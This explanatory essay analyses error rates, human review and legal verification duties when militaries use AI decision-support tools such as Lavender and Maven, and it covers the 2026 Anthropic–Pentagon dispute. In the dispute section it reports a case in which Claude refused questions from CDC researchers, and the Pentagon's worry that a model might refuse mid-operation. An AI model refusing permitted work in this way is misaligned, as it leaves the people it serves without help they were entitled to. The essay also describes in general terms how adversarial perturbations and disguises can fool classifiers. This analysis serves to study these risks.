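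The reported 90 percent, unlike the figures in the invented example, is the share of flags that were right, because staff drew the sample from people the system had already flagged. A commander needs to know that share. Getting nine flags in ten right across 2.3 million residents would be a considerable technical feat, since the system could wrongly flag only about one non-member in 600. But if the rate held for all 37,000 people flagged, about 3,700 of them were flagged in error.

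There are several reasons to doubt that Lavender's reported 10 percent error rate held. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting from it, so a civilian could be affiliated with Hamas. +972 Magazine describes the 10 percent as people outside the military wing, but checking affiliation would not have shown whether someone belonged to that wing. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender also said that the training data included civil defence workers, which in his view made the program more likely to pick out civilians. If the checkers relied on the same records as Lavender, they would have missed some of its mistakes. Sampling error is a smaller concern, since with 30 errors in a sample of 300, the true rate would probably lie between 7 and 14 percent.

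The threshold also changed. The senior officer said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the number of people marked depended on where the army set it. The people added by a lower threshold resemble known militants less, so more of the flags on them will be wrong. Suppose that 27,000 flags are 90 percent right and that a lower threshold adds 10,000 that are only 60 percent right. The overall accuracy falls to 82 percent, and the number of wrong flags rises from 2,700 to 6,700. An accuracy figure from a sample checked at the original threshold would not apply at the lower one.

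The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that Lavender is a general-purpose database for cross-referencing existing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It says its rules forbid analysts to identify someone as a target solely because that person appears in the database. An analyst must examine the intelligence, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. The IDF adds that the tools make its analysts' work more precise and less prone to error. The statement gives no error rate or review time of its own.

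Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the IDF's and the officers' accounts "at least partially consonant". In both, a machine processes the data first, but they differ on how much checking follows. Armies don't always follow their own rules, and the IDF is describing its rules, while the officers were describing what they did in the first weeks of the war.

Their accounts of the tool itself are harder to reconcile. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military data science centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. This sounds much more like a classifier than a database, although he may have been talking about another tool.

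Other reporting supports the general concern but does not confirm the figures. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In December 2024, The Jerusalem Post relayed a report that senior Israeli officers had debated the quality of intelligence gathered by AI and whether the AI's recommendations got enough scrutiny.

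### Where errors enter

In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, the legal scholar Renato Wolf (2025) uses the Lavender report as an illustration, without assuming that it is accurate. He divides the process into stages and argues that the duty to verify applies at each one, because a mistake at any stage can kill a civilian. The table lists his stages alongside what +972 Magazine's sources alleged.

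| Stage | How an error gets in | What the sources alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which groups are lawful targets | The category includes civilians | At times the army defined "operative" broadly enough to take in police |
| Choosing the method | A fast method makes more mistakes than a slow one | Software replaced a lengthy check of each person |
| Choosing the features | Civilians share them | Militants' relatives had similar communication patterns |
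| Classifying each person | The program malfunctions, or an operator passes a wrong flag | Officers checked only that the person was a man |
| Identifying and locating the person | The system follows somebody else, or picks the wrong place | Targets had given their phones to relatives, and some were not at home |

Much of Wolf's analysis concerns the choice of features. The law permits an attack on a fighter because of what he does or which force he belongs to, but a program often can't observe that directly, so it relies on proxy features, which are signs that tend to go with membership. Uniforms have long served this purpose very well. Where fighters don't wear them, developers combine many weak signs, and each fighter shows only some of them. In Wolf's example, people who show every sign are targets with 99 percent probability, but only half of the real targets show them all. An army that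 insists on a full match will miss half of its enemies, so it has a strong incentive to accept partial matches, even though this means misidentifying more civilians as targets.

Wolf also points out that such systems separate two judgments that a soldier usually makes together. A soldier who sees an enemy uniform classifies and locates the person in one glance. A system that flags a name in a database has to find the person later, perhaps by tracking his phone. If the flags and the tracking are each right nine times in ten, and their errors are independent, the attack reaches a correctly flagged person 81 percent of the time. Staff who tested only the flags would miss the tracking errors.

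Wolf uses the term "rate of false positives" in one place for the share of non-targets that a system flags, and in another for the share of flags that are wrong. In the invented population of 100,000, the first is 10 percent and the second is 92 percent. A legal adviser who approved a system based on the first figure might find the second unacceptable.

### New conditions, deception and opacity

A classifier's tested error rate applies to conditions like those of the test, and war changes conditions quickly. A book by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit, cited by +972 Magazine, lists changing phones every few months as a feature that could raise a person's rating. But one of the magazine's sources said that in wartime Palestinians change phones constantly, because they lose them or hand them to relatives. A sign that distinguished militants from their neighbours before the war might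 have meant very little once the bombing began. Wolf gives the example of a program trained on data in which nearly all the fighters belong to one ethnic group and the civilians to another. If an army then uses it where the civilians share the fighters' ethnicity, it may flag them for their dress or appearance.

The enemy also has a reason to change the conditions deliberately. Dummy tanks and camouflage have long fooled human observers, and software adds some new weaknesses. Computer scientists have known since about 2013 that altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make a classifier change its label. An enemy who captures the program, or builds a similar one, can test disguises in private until one works. That disguise should then work against every weapon that runs the same software, whereas ten human lookouts might each notice something different.

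Many classifiers are also opaque, because they combine so many weighted features that nobody can say in ordinary terms why a case got its score. People can't fully explain how they recognise a face, either. An officer can still check a machine's target by sending someone to look at the house or by asking a person who knows the suspect. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, an opinion article, therefore goes too far in concluding that an officer who approves such a target "is not verifying anything".

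An opaque classifier makes it harder to tell whether a second source is independent. An officer may not know that a high score came mainly from one phone's data. If he then treats an intercepted call from that phone as confirmation, he has counted one piece of evidence twice.

### Language models that summarise reports

A language model such as Claude, which reportedly summarised documents for Maven, has some of the same weaknesses. It writes by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next, so it can produce a sentence that reads well and fits the rest of the report but has no support in the source. In the lawsuit between Claude's maker, Anthropic, and the Pentagon, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) treats it as undisputed that such models can reproduce mistaken judgments from their training data.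 It adds that the risks grow when a model acts with little or no human supervision.

If a model had summarised the screeners' chat messages over Uruzgan, it might have left out the children, turned a possible rifle into a rifle, or added a machine gun because reports about insurgent convoys often mention one. An officer could catch the invented gun fairly easily by checking each statement against its source message. The omission of the children would be harder to notice, because nothing in the summary would prompt him to look for them. He would have to read the original messages, which the summary was meant to save him from doing.

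People also leave things out of summaries, as the NSA did in 1964. The main differences with a model are scale and how doubt comes across. An analyst may sound unsure on the telephone, but a model's prose is usually just as smooth where the source is weak. A model can also write summaries for a dozen headquarters in a minute. If they all contain the same invented detail, an officer who compares them may take their agreement for confirmation. Staff can measure omissions in advance by comparing a few hundred summaries with the originals.

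### Approving a type of target

With an autonomous weapon, the commander approves a type of target, an area and a period instead of each target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require anyone to approve each target or control the weapon by hand. A person has to assess the environment and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

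In practice the change may be smaller than it sounds. Blanchard and Bruun note that the distinction between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems can be unclear, depending on how an army uses them. If an officer approves nearly every target the system flags after a few seconds, whoever set the threshold for flagging has more or less approved a type of target already, whatever the formal procedure.

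Choosing the area and period in which a weapon operates is a form of verification. Suppose a weapon recognises 95 percent of tanks and mistakes one tractor in 200 for a tank. On a front with 40 tanks and 20 tractors, it will attack about 38 tanks and almost certainly no tractors. In a farming district at harvest time, with 4 tanks and 800 tractors, the same weapon with the same target profile will attack about 4 of each. A commander who can't inspect the software can still find out whether it is harvest time, and he can keep the period short so that his information doesn't go out of date while the weapon is searching.

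The commander has to take the rest on trust. He relies on the people who tested the weapon, perhaps years earlier and in another country, to establish whether it can distinguish a tank from a tractor. Their answer is another report that he can't check for himself.

### What a flawless test proves

Suppose that a weapon passes every trial. If it makes a mistake with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no mistakes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that such a test leaves open at 95 percent confidence, set that chance to 5 percent:

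(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So after 300 flawless trials the error rate could still be about 1 percent, and after 3,000 it could be about 0.1 percent. The true rate may be far lower. These figures are only upper bounds, set so that a weapon with a higher error rate would have had less than one chance in 20 of completing the test without a mistake.

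Whether an error rate of 0.1 percent is good enough depends on how many civilian vehicles the weapons examine. If they examine 50,000 during a campaign, that rate means 50 wrongful attacks. Lowering the upper limit on wrongful attacks to five would take 30,000 trials without a mistake.

The trials also have to be independent. Testers might take 3,000 pictures of the same 30 trucks, but a weapon that misclassifies one truck will probably misclassify it in most pictures of it. The pictures therefore count as something closer to 30 trials, and the limit rises to about 10 percent. Simulated trials have a similar weakness if they all rest on the same programmers' assumptions.

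Trials can't show how a system will perform in conditions the testers left out, however many they run. A perfect record in the desert is little evidence of how it will perform in snow, or against an enemy who has hung farm equipment on his tanks. A software update can also change the error rate, so the old record may not apply to the new version. Even good testing helps only if people act on the results, and the Patriot crews' training never included the system's test results.

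### Where machines do better

All of this should be compared with how people perform, and their error rates are often unknown. No army tests an intelligence officer on 3,000 cases with known answers, and he would perform differently at the end of a long night than at the start. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why a system with AI should flag more civilians than one without it. The senior officer who described the 20-second reviews defended Lavender on similar grounds, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before.

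A fixed program gives the same score to the same data at any hour, regardless of fear or grief. The crew of the Vincennes might have benefited from that consistency. But the program also repeats its mistakes, so ten copies reviewing a list will all miss the same thing, whereas one of ten analysts may notice what the others missed.

Machines are also better than people at tedious comparisons, such as checking every site on a long target list against last month's picture. A program can record the data, software version, score and threshold for every flag, so investigators can run the case again, which they could not do with the informant at Kunduz.

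Such records could also improve calibration during a war if somebody established afterwards who had been hit, but this is often not done. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says there was no indication that the military had a process for correcting the model while it was in operational use. Without one, a system can log thousands of flags over the course of a war without becoming more accurate.

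### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had a public dispute over the reliability of AI for autonomous weapons. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. According to the California court, the Pentagon told Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

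In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence. But he objected that today's frontier AI systems, the most advanced general-purpose models, "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said such weapons could not exercise the judgment of professional troops and needed guardrails that don't yet exist. The Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on making the systems more reliable.

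The Pentagon mainly objected to letting a private company set limits on military operations. Defense Secretary Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. The Pentagon also said that it did not intend to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. By the Pentagon's account, then, the restriction prevented nothing that the military had planned.

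The Pentagon had its own reliability argument. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department feared that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Its evidence included an earlier case in which Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The California court found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve the problem.

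After Anthropic refused to give way, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The California court struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the other, finding the concern about refusals reasonable. Anthropic asked that court to reconsider (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, October 2026). In November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, still called the company a risk (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Neither ruling settles whether a model like Claude could tell a lawful target from an unlawful one.

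Anthropic feared that a weapon would attack when it shouldn't, while the Pentagon feared that a model would refuse when it was needed. A commander has reason to care about both errors, and reducing one can increase the other, as happens when a classifier's threshold is changed. Neither side presented much quantitative evidence. Amodei's statement gives no error rates for the models or for the troops he compares them with. The Congressional Research Service says the military is not publicly known to use any frontier model in an autonomous weapon, so there is no public record of how well one performs in that role.

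A proper test would probably need both Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic knows how its models behave and where they tend to fail, but the California court found that it has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses them. The Pentagon knows the conditions in which a weapon would operate, and the trials would have to resemble those conditions. Amodei's judgment concerned the models of February 2026. Later models may well be more reliable, but a commander would need new trials to know.

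## Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

The usual answer to an unreliable model or classifier is to have a person review its output before anyone acts on it, but the review helps only if that person notices errors. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that human supervision "collapses under realistic operational conditions" and turns into rubber-stamping. Cadets and soldiers in recent experiments deferred to machines much less readily than that, but the experiments left out most of the pressures that worry the group.

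### Why people trust a machine too much or too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment, leads to two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that look for flaws in software, borrows the names for these mistakes from research on people. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, such as by approving a school as a target because the database calls it a naval facility. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem that the machine did not flag, such as by failing to ask how old the entry is because no warning appeared.

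Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than the alternative. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the Vincennes as an example and states that Aegis had identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the officers actually disregarded a correct altitude reading.

Deferring to a machine can be reasonable. A reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time would usually do well to accept the output of a system that is right 95 percent of the time. Deference is a bias when the reviewer relies on the system more than its record warrants, or ignores evidence in front of him.

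People skip checking partly because it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

Checking a system seems pointless when it has a good record. If the system is right 98 times in 100 and a proper check takes half an hour, a reviewer works about 25 hours for every mistake he finds. Kahn and colleagues quote a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. But *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research showing that people tend to distrust a normally reliable system once they have seen it fail.

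The way a system displays its answer also affects whether people catch its mistakes. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines a targeting screen on which an AI highlights a single building while the aircraft overhead have only minutes of fuel left. The commander is likely to ask whether to strike that building and may not consider the others. Explanations do not reliably help. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task oneself.

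Concern about blame can also lead people to follow a machine or to reject its advice. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which a person follows a machine partly to share the guilt with it. But Kahn and colleagues note that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, so an officer may find it safer to reject a recommended strike than to approve one that turns out to be wrong.

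### An aircraft test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn tested some of these ideas on 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and some of the aircraft's features were hidden.

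In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice, and could then change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and was described either as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still being in testing. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot are better judges of when to rely on it.

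Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. A group that rarely switches may be good at spotting bad advice or just stubborn. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence for the first explanation. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the changes made by those who knew least about AI were for the better, compared with nearly 70 percent for those who knew most.

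### The West Point study

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same test at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where Samotin works. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey in return for bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course grade.

Defense One (2026) describes the comparison group as a demographically similar sample of the public. The group was the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They took the test in 2022, and many were not American, so the study does not compare cadets with the American public of 2025.

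The results favoured the prediction that cadets' training would make them more careful than civilians about trusting machines. The opposing prediction was that cadets might trust machines more, because they expect to fight at high speed and may not understand AI's limits.

| | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
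| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The analysis used only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all those rounds, including ones where the AI was right. The estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 percent cover only rounds where the AI was wrong, and allow for differences in age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and knowledge of it. Their 95 percent confidence intervals do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets, 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the others). By these estimates, cadets made this mistake about once in every 12 rounds where the AI was wrong, less than half as often as the others.

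Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion, their term for the last row of the table, was far more common than automation bias in both groups. That conclusion is doubtful. If the AI was right in about half of the 516 rounds, then by this count the cadets rejected correct advice nearly nine times out of ten, which is hard to believe when they scored 77 percent in practice. The count seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

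Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made hardly any difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to the descriptions, but the descriptions did not predict accuracy, because the experimenters had made the advice right or wrong at random in both cases. The cadets would be as vulnerable to a false claim about testing as the Centcom staff were to the belief that Maven flagged stale entries.

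It is also unclear why the cadets did better. The researchers suggest military education and exposure to AI as reasons, but say they cannot prove it. Their regression gives little support to exposure to AI as a reason, because knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once they controlled for which group a person was in.

Perhaps the cadets tried harder than the comparison group, which scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers. A *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern in other fields. Nine of the studies it covered found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias used experts doing work like their own.

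### Experiments with other soldiers

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes the largest military experiment, which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a decision-support system used in targeting. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the experiment found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

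*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap disappeared when participants got more detailed information, and the team found no automation bias. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

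The result is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically trust a machine over a colleague. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a machine's mistakes, because a person can approve fewer strikes overall and still approve the wrong ones. Closing the gap with more information is an improvement only if the system deserves as much trust as the officers.

Dobos and colleagues came closer to measuring mistakes. They had 81 Australian officer cadets watch twelve filmed scenes of about 20 seconds each, as if they were operating a remote-controlled gun, and click to shoot anyone who showed hostile intent. Some scenes carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions, whether they were right or wrong, though with 81 participants the researchers could have missed a small effect.

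The cadets could see whether a man was holding a rifle or a camera. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants in a simulated drone mission sorted ambiguous pictures into enemies and civilians, then received feedback from an AI agent without knowing that it was random. The researchers concluded that participants trusted the agent too much. The task was not meant to resemble real target identification, but Horowitz and Kahn also found that people switched their answers more often when the aircraft was harder to see, by about 3.5 percentage points for AI advice. People seem better at resisting a machine's advice when they have their own evidence, which a commander looking at a symbol on a map often lacks.

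An adviser can still sway people who have worked with it for months. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a talking robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. They then faced a dilemma about whether to sacrifice soldiers or civilians. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a person. Of these 30, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended the opposite. Because the dilemma had no correct answer, the study measures influence rather than error.

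There is less evidence from more senior officers. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what shaped their trust in AI, but did not test whether they could spot its errors.

### What a survey leaves out of combat

The aircraft experiments probably made machine errors easier to resist than they would be in a command post. Participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the ways to reduce over-reliance. By contrast, the people who reviewed the Minab site started with the label "naval facility". The experimental AI was also wrong about half the time, far more often than an army would accept. If people are less careful with accurate systems, as the earlier research suggests, these results may not apply to a system that is wrong once in 50 cases.

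Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only errors of commission. Participants always saw the aircraft, so the study could not test whether people overlook one that the AI fails to mention. In Talbert's triage trap, the software selects which options reach the commander, and even a careful review of the highlighted building would not reveal what the software had left out.

A 12-minute survey also cannot reproduce conditions such as a night without sleep, friends under fire, or a superior waiting for an answer. Defense One reports that the researchers wanted to test whether the pressures of battle would make soldiers trust faulty outputs, but almost the only pressure in the task was a time limit of a few seconds. Under real pressure, a tired officer may accept whatever the screen shows, but one who knows that people will die may check more carefully than he would in a survey. The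 *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, all of which would be different in a war.

Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with sergeants, officers from other services and people further into their careers. They also point out that an army could cause the same mistakes, even if no individual was biased, through procedures that required staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warranted.

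### How long a review can take

A thousand targets in 24 hours, roughly the pace of the first day of the war on Iran, is one every 86 seconds. But a target does not necessarily get only 86 seconds of attention, because several teams can work at once:

time per target = number of teams × hours worked by each ÷ number of targets

With 50 teams at work at all times, each target gets 72 minutes. This requires about 100 teams on twelve-hour shifts. If the army has only 50 teams in total, each target gets 36 minutes. A commander who insists on approving every target himself has 86 seconds for each, however many teams he has, so he is mostly approving the teams' conclusions.

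Preparation can add much more time. If the same 50 teams had spent ten eight-hour days on the list before the war, each target would have had another four hours. This works only for deliberate targets. A former senior military official says in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) that forces get through their prepared list in about two weeks and then demand new targets quickly. Review time is therefore likely to shrink as a war goes on, even if the number of strikes stays the same.

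Automation often also reduces the number of reviewers. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which an American corps using Maven, with only 20 people, performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. If those 20 people each worked a twelve-hour shift and reviewed targets on their own, a thousand targets a day would get about 14 minutes each. The army could keep some of the other staff as reviewers, but saving staff is part of the attraction. In a four-day US Air Force exercise, Maven software gave recommendations to teams handling dynamic targets. Military Times' *Air Force experiments with using AI to seek combat targets* (2025) gives the stated aims as faster decisions and less mental load.

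One Israeli officer described 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets. At that rate, one person could review a thousand targets in less than six hours. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. But even a longer review would not have helped much if the reviewing officer had only Lavender's own output to look at.

Extra time helps a reviewer only if they can spend it on other evidence. In the harder aircraft rounds, one identifying feature was completely hidden. Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their main analysis because nobody could have verified the advice. Another hour with the same picture would not have revealed the feature. At Minab, too, a recent satellite photograph would have helped a reviewer more than extra time with the database entry.

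Ordering people to check doesn't ensure they do it properly, either. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory verification can become "ceremonial", or can make users more attached to a view that was wrong from the start. The paper is about accountants, but a targeting officer with many checks to complete could easily fall into the same habit.

### Comparing people and machines

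People make serious mistakes without any machine to mislead them, as they did in Uruzgan and Kunduz. So the fact that reviewers miss some of a machine's errors is not enough reason to reject the machine. An army would need to compare the error rates of people alone, the machine alone, and the two together on the same cases.

A human reviewer and a machine together can do worse than the machine alone. Suppose a machine lists 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer who distrusts the machine but can't tell valid targets from wrong ones rejects 20 of the 90 valid targets and only 2 of the wrong ones. The army then attacks 78 targets, of which 8 are wrong. The share of wrong targets has risen from 10 percent to 10.3, and the army has lost 20 valid targets.

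The West Point figures don't provide this comparison, because they count only changes of answer. A cadet who was already wrong when the AI agreed with him had no reason to switch, so the figure for automation bias does not include him. This may be the most dangerous case, because the AI's mistake seems to confirm the cadet's own.

The comparison must also account for how many attacks each arrangement makes possible. In the following invented example, the analysts and the machine are equally accurate, and reviewers catch half of the machine's errors without rejecting any valid targets.

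| Who chooses the targets | Targets listed | Wrong targets listed | Wrong targets attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Machine with reviewers, same volume | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Machine alone | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Machine with reviewers | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |

If the number of targets stays the same, adding the machine halves the number of wrongful attacks. With ten times as many targets, the reviewers are just as good and the error rate is still about half what it was, but the army makes five times as many wrongful attacks as the analysts did alone. To bring wrongful attacks back down to ten, the reviewers would have to catch 90 of the 100 errors.

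Shereshevsky considers the increase in the number of targets a more serious risk than automation bias, though he stresses that his argument is theoretical. He compares a human process that finds 100 targets a year with a system that produces 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. The error rate would have to fall by a factor of about 180 to keep the number of wrongful attacks constant. He leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would show much more restraint without such systems, or would attack as many targets as their analysts could find.

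## What the law requires of a commander who cannot verify

The central rule on verification is Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The duty falls on the people who "plan or decide upon" an attack. They must take every feasible step to check that each target is a military objective, and not a civilian, a civilian object or something under special protection. The law of armed conflict regulates how people prepare and carry out attacks but sets no maximum error rate for commanders, analysts or machines, so a commander who kills civilians by mistake has not necessarily broken it.

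A commander therefore needs a positive reason to believe that a target is military, and an absence of reports about civilians is not enough. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats that phrase as critical because it requires an assessment of what the object is when the attack takes place, which a file that was correct ten years earlier does not provide.

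The duty continues after somebody approves the target. Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout an operation. Anyone who can stop an attack must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. When Britain joined the Protocol, it declared that the duty to cancel or suspend binds only people with the authority and the practical possibility to do so.

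### When the attacker is in doubt

Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must presume that the person is. Article 52(3) also sets a presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses, places of worship and schools. An attacker who doubts whether such an object is being used to support the enemy's military action must presume that it is not.

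Both presumptions apply only when someone has a doubt. Reviewers of the Minab site reportedly had none, so they probably saw no reason to apply a rule that explicitly covers schools. The duty to verify has to come first because it requires people to look for reasons to doubt.

The Protocol does not specify how much doubt is too much. In its commentary on the treaty, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote that even slight doubt obliges a commander to call for more information. Britain declared that the presumption about people applies only when substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override his duty to protect his troops. These positions could be reconciled by requiring a commander to check again if there is slight doubt, but to call off the attack only if substantial doubt remains.

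In the invented target list, one check left 920 sites, of which 20 were civilian. A commander who knew this proportion would have about a 2 percent doubt about each site and no reason to doubt one more than another. No treaty or judgment settles whether he may attack them all. But if a second check would take a few minutes per site and remove most of the errors, he would find it hard to argue that he had done everything feasible if he skipped it.

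### Which countries the rules bind

Most states have joined the Protocol and are bound by it, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not joined. All three must still follow customary international law, the rules that states accept as binding through their general practice. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) applies the duty to verify to the war in Iran on this basis. The ICRC's study of customary law found that the same duty applies in conflicts with armed groups, such as those in Uruzgan and Kunduz.

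The United States long disputed that customary law included a legal presumption of civilian status for people or objects. The Pentagon's 2015 *Law of War Manual* stated that there was none, though it forbade attacks based on merely hypothetical or speculative ideas about a target. In July 2023 the Pentagon rewrote the passage. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

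This brought the American rule much closer to the Protocol, but the rule leaves open how strong the information has to be. At Minab the targeting database "indicated" a naval facility. If a single old entry is enough to overcome the presumption, it protects very few of the buildings that need it. A commander who reads the presumption together with the duty to verify would have to ask when someone last confirmed the entry.

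### What counts as feasible

Several states defined "feasible" when they joined the Protocol as whatever is practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Some delegations at the drafting conference wanted those circumstances to include everything relevant to the success of military operations. In paragraph 2198 of its commentary, the ICRC objected that this reading was too broad, because an army could use it to neglect the precautions altogether.

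In paragraph 2195 of its commentary, the ICRC accepted that commanders who cannot see the target will rely on information from others, particularly for long-range attacks, and cannot have personal knowledge of every objective. But they remain responsible, and the information needs a serious check for accuracy, partly because an enemy may set up false targets or disguise real ones. The commentary is influential but doesn't bind states.

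A committee that advised the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign called the obligation to do everything feasible "high but not absolute" in paragraph 29 of its report. It said that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets, and must direct his forces to use the available technical means to identify them. It gave commanders and aircrews some discretion over which resources to use. It added that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily make them inadequate.

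That last remark is sensible about a system as a whole, but an army that relied on that reasoning would need to know the system's error rate. One school among more than 1,000 targets would be a rate of about 0.1 percent, but only if all the other targets were correct, and the public has no count of those. *Mistakes in War*, a law article on the US military's own assessments of civilian casualties, concludes that errors in American counterterrorism strikes are far more common than generally acknowledged. It attributes some of them to a system that does little to learn from its mistakes. Even if a system is generally good, that does not excuse a person who skips an easy check on a particular target.

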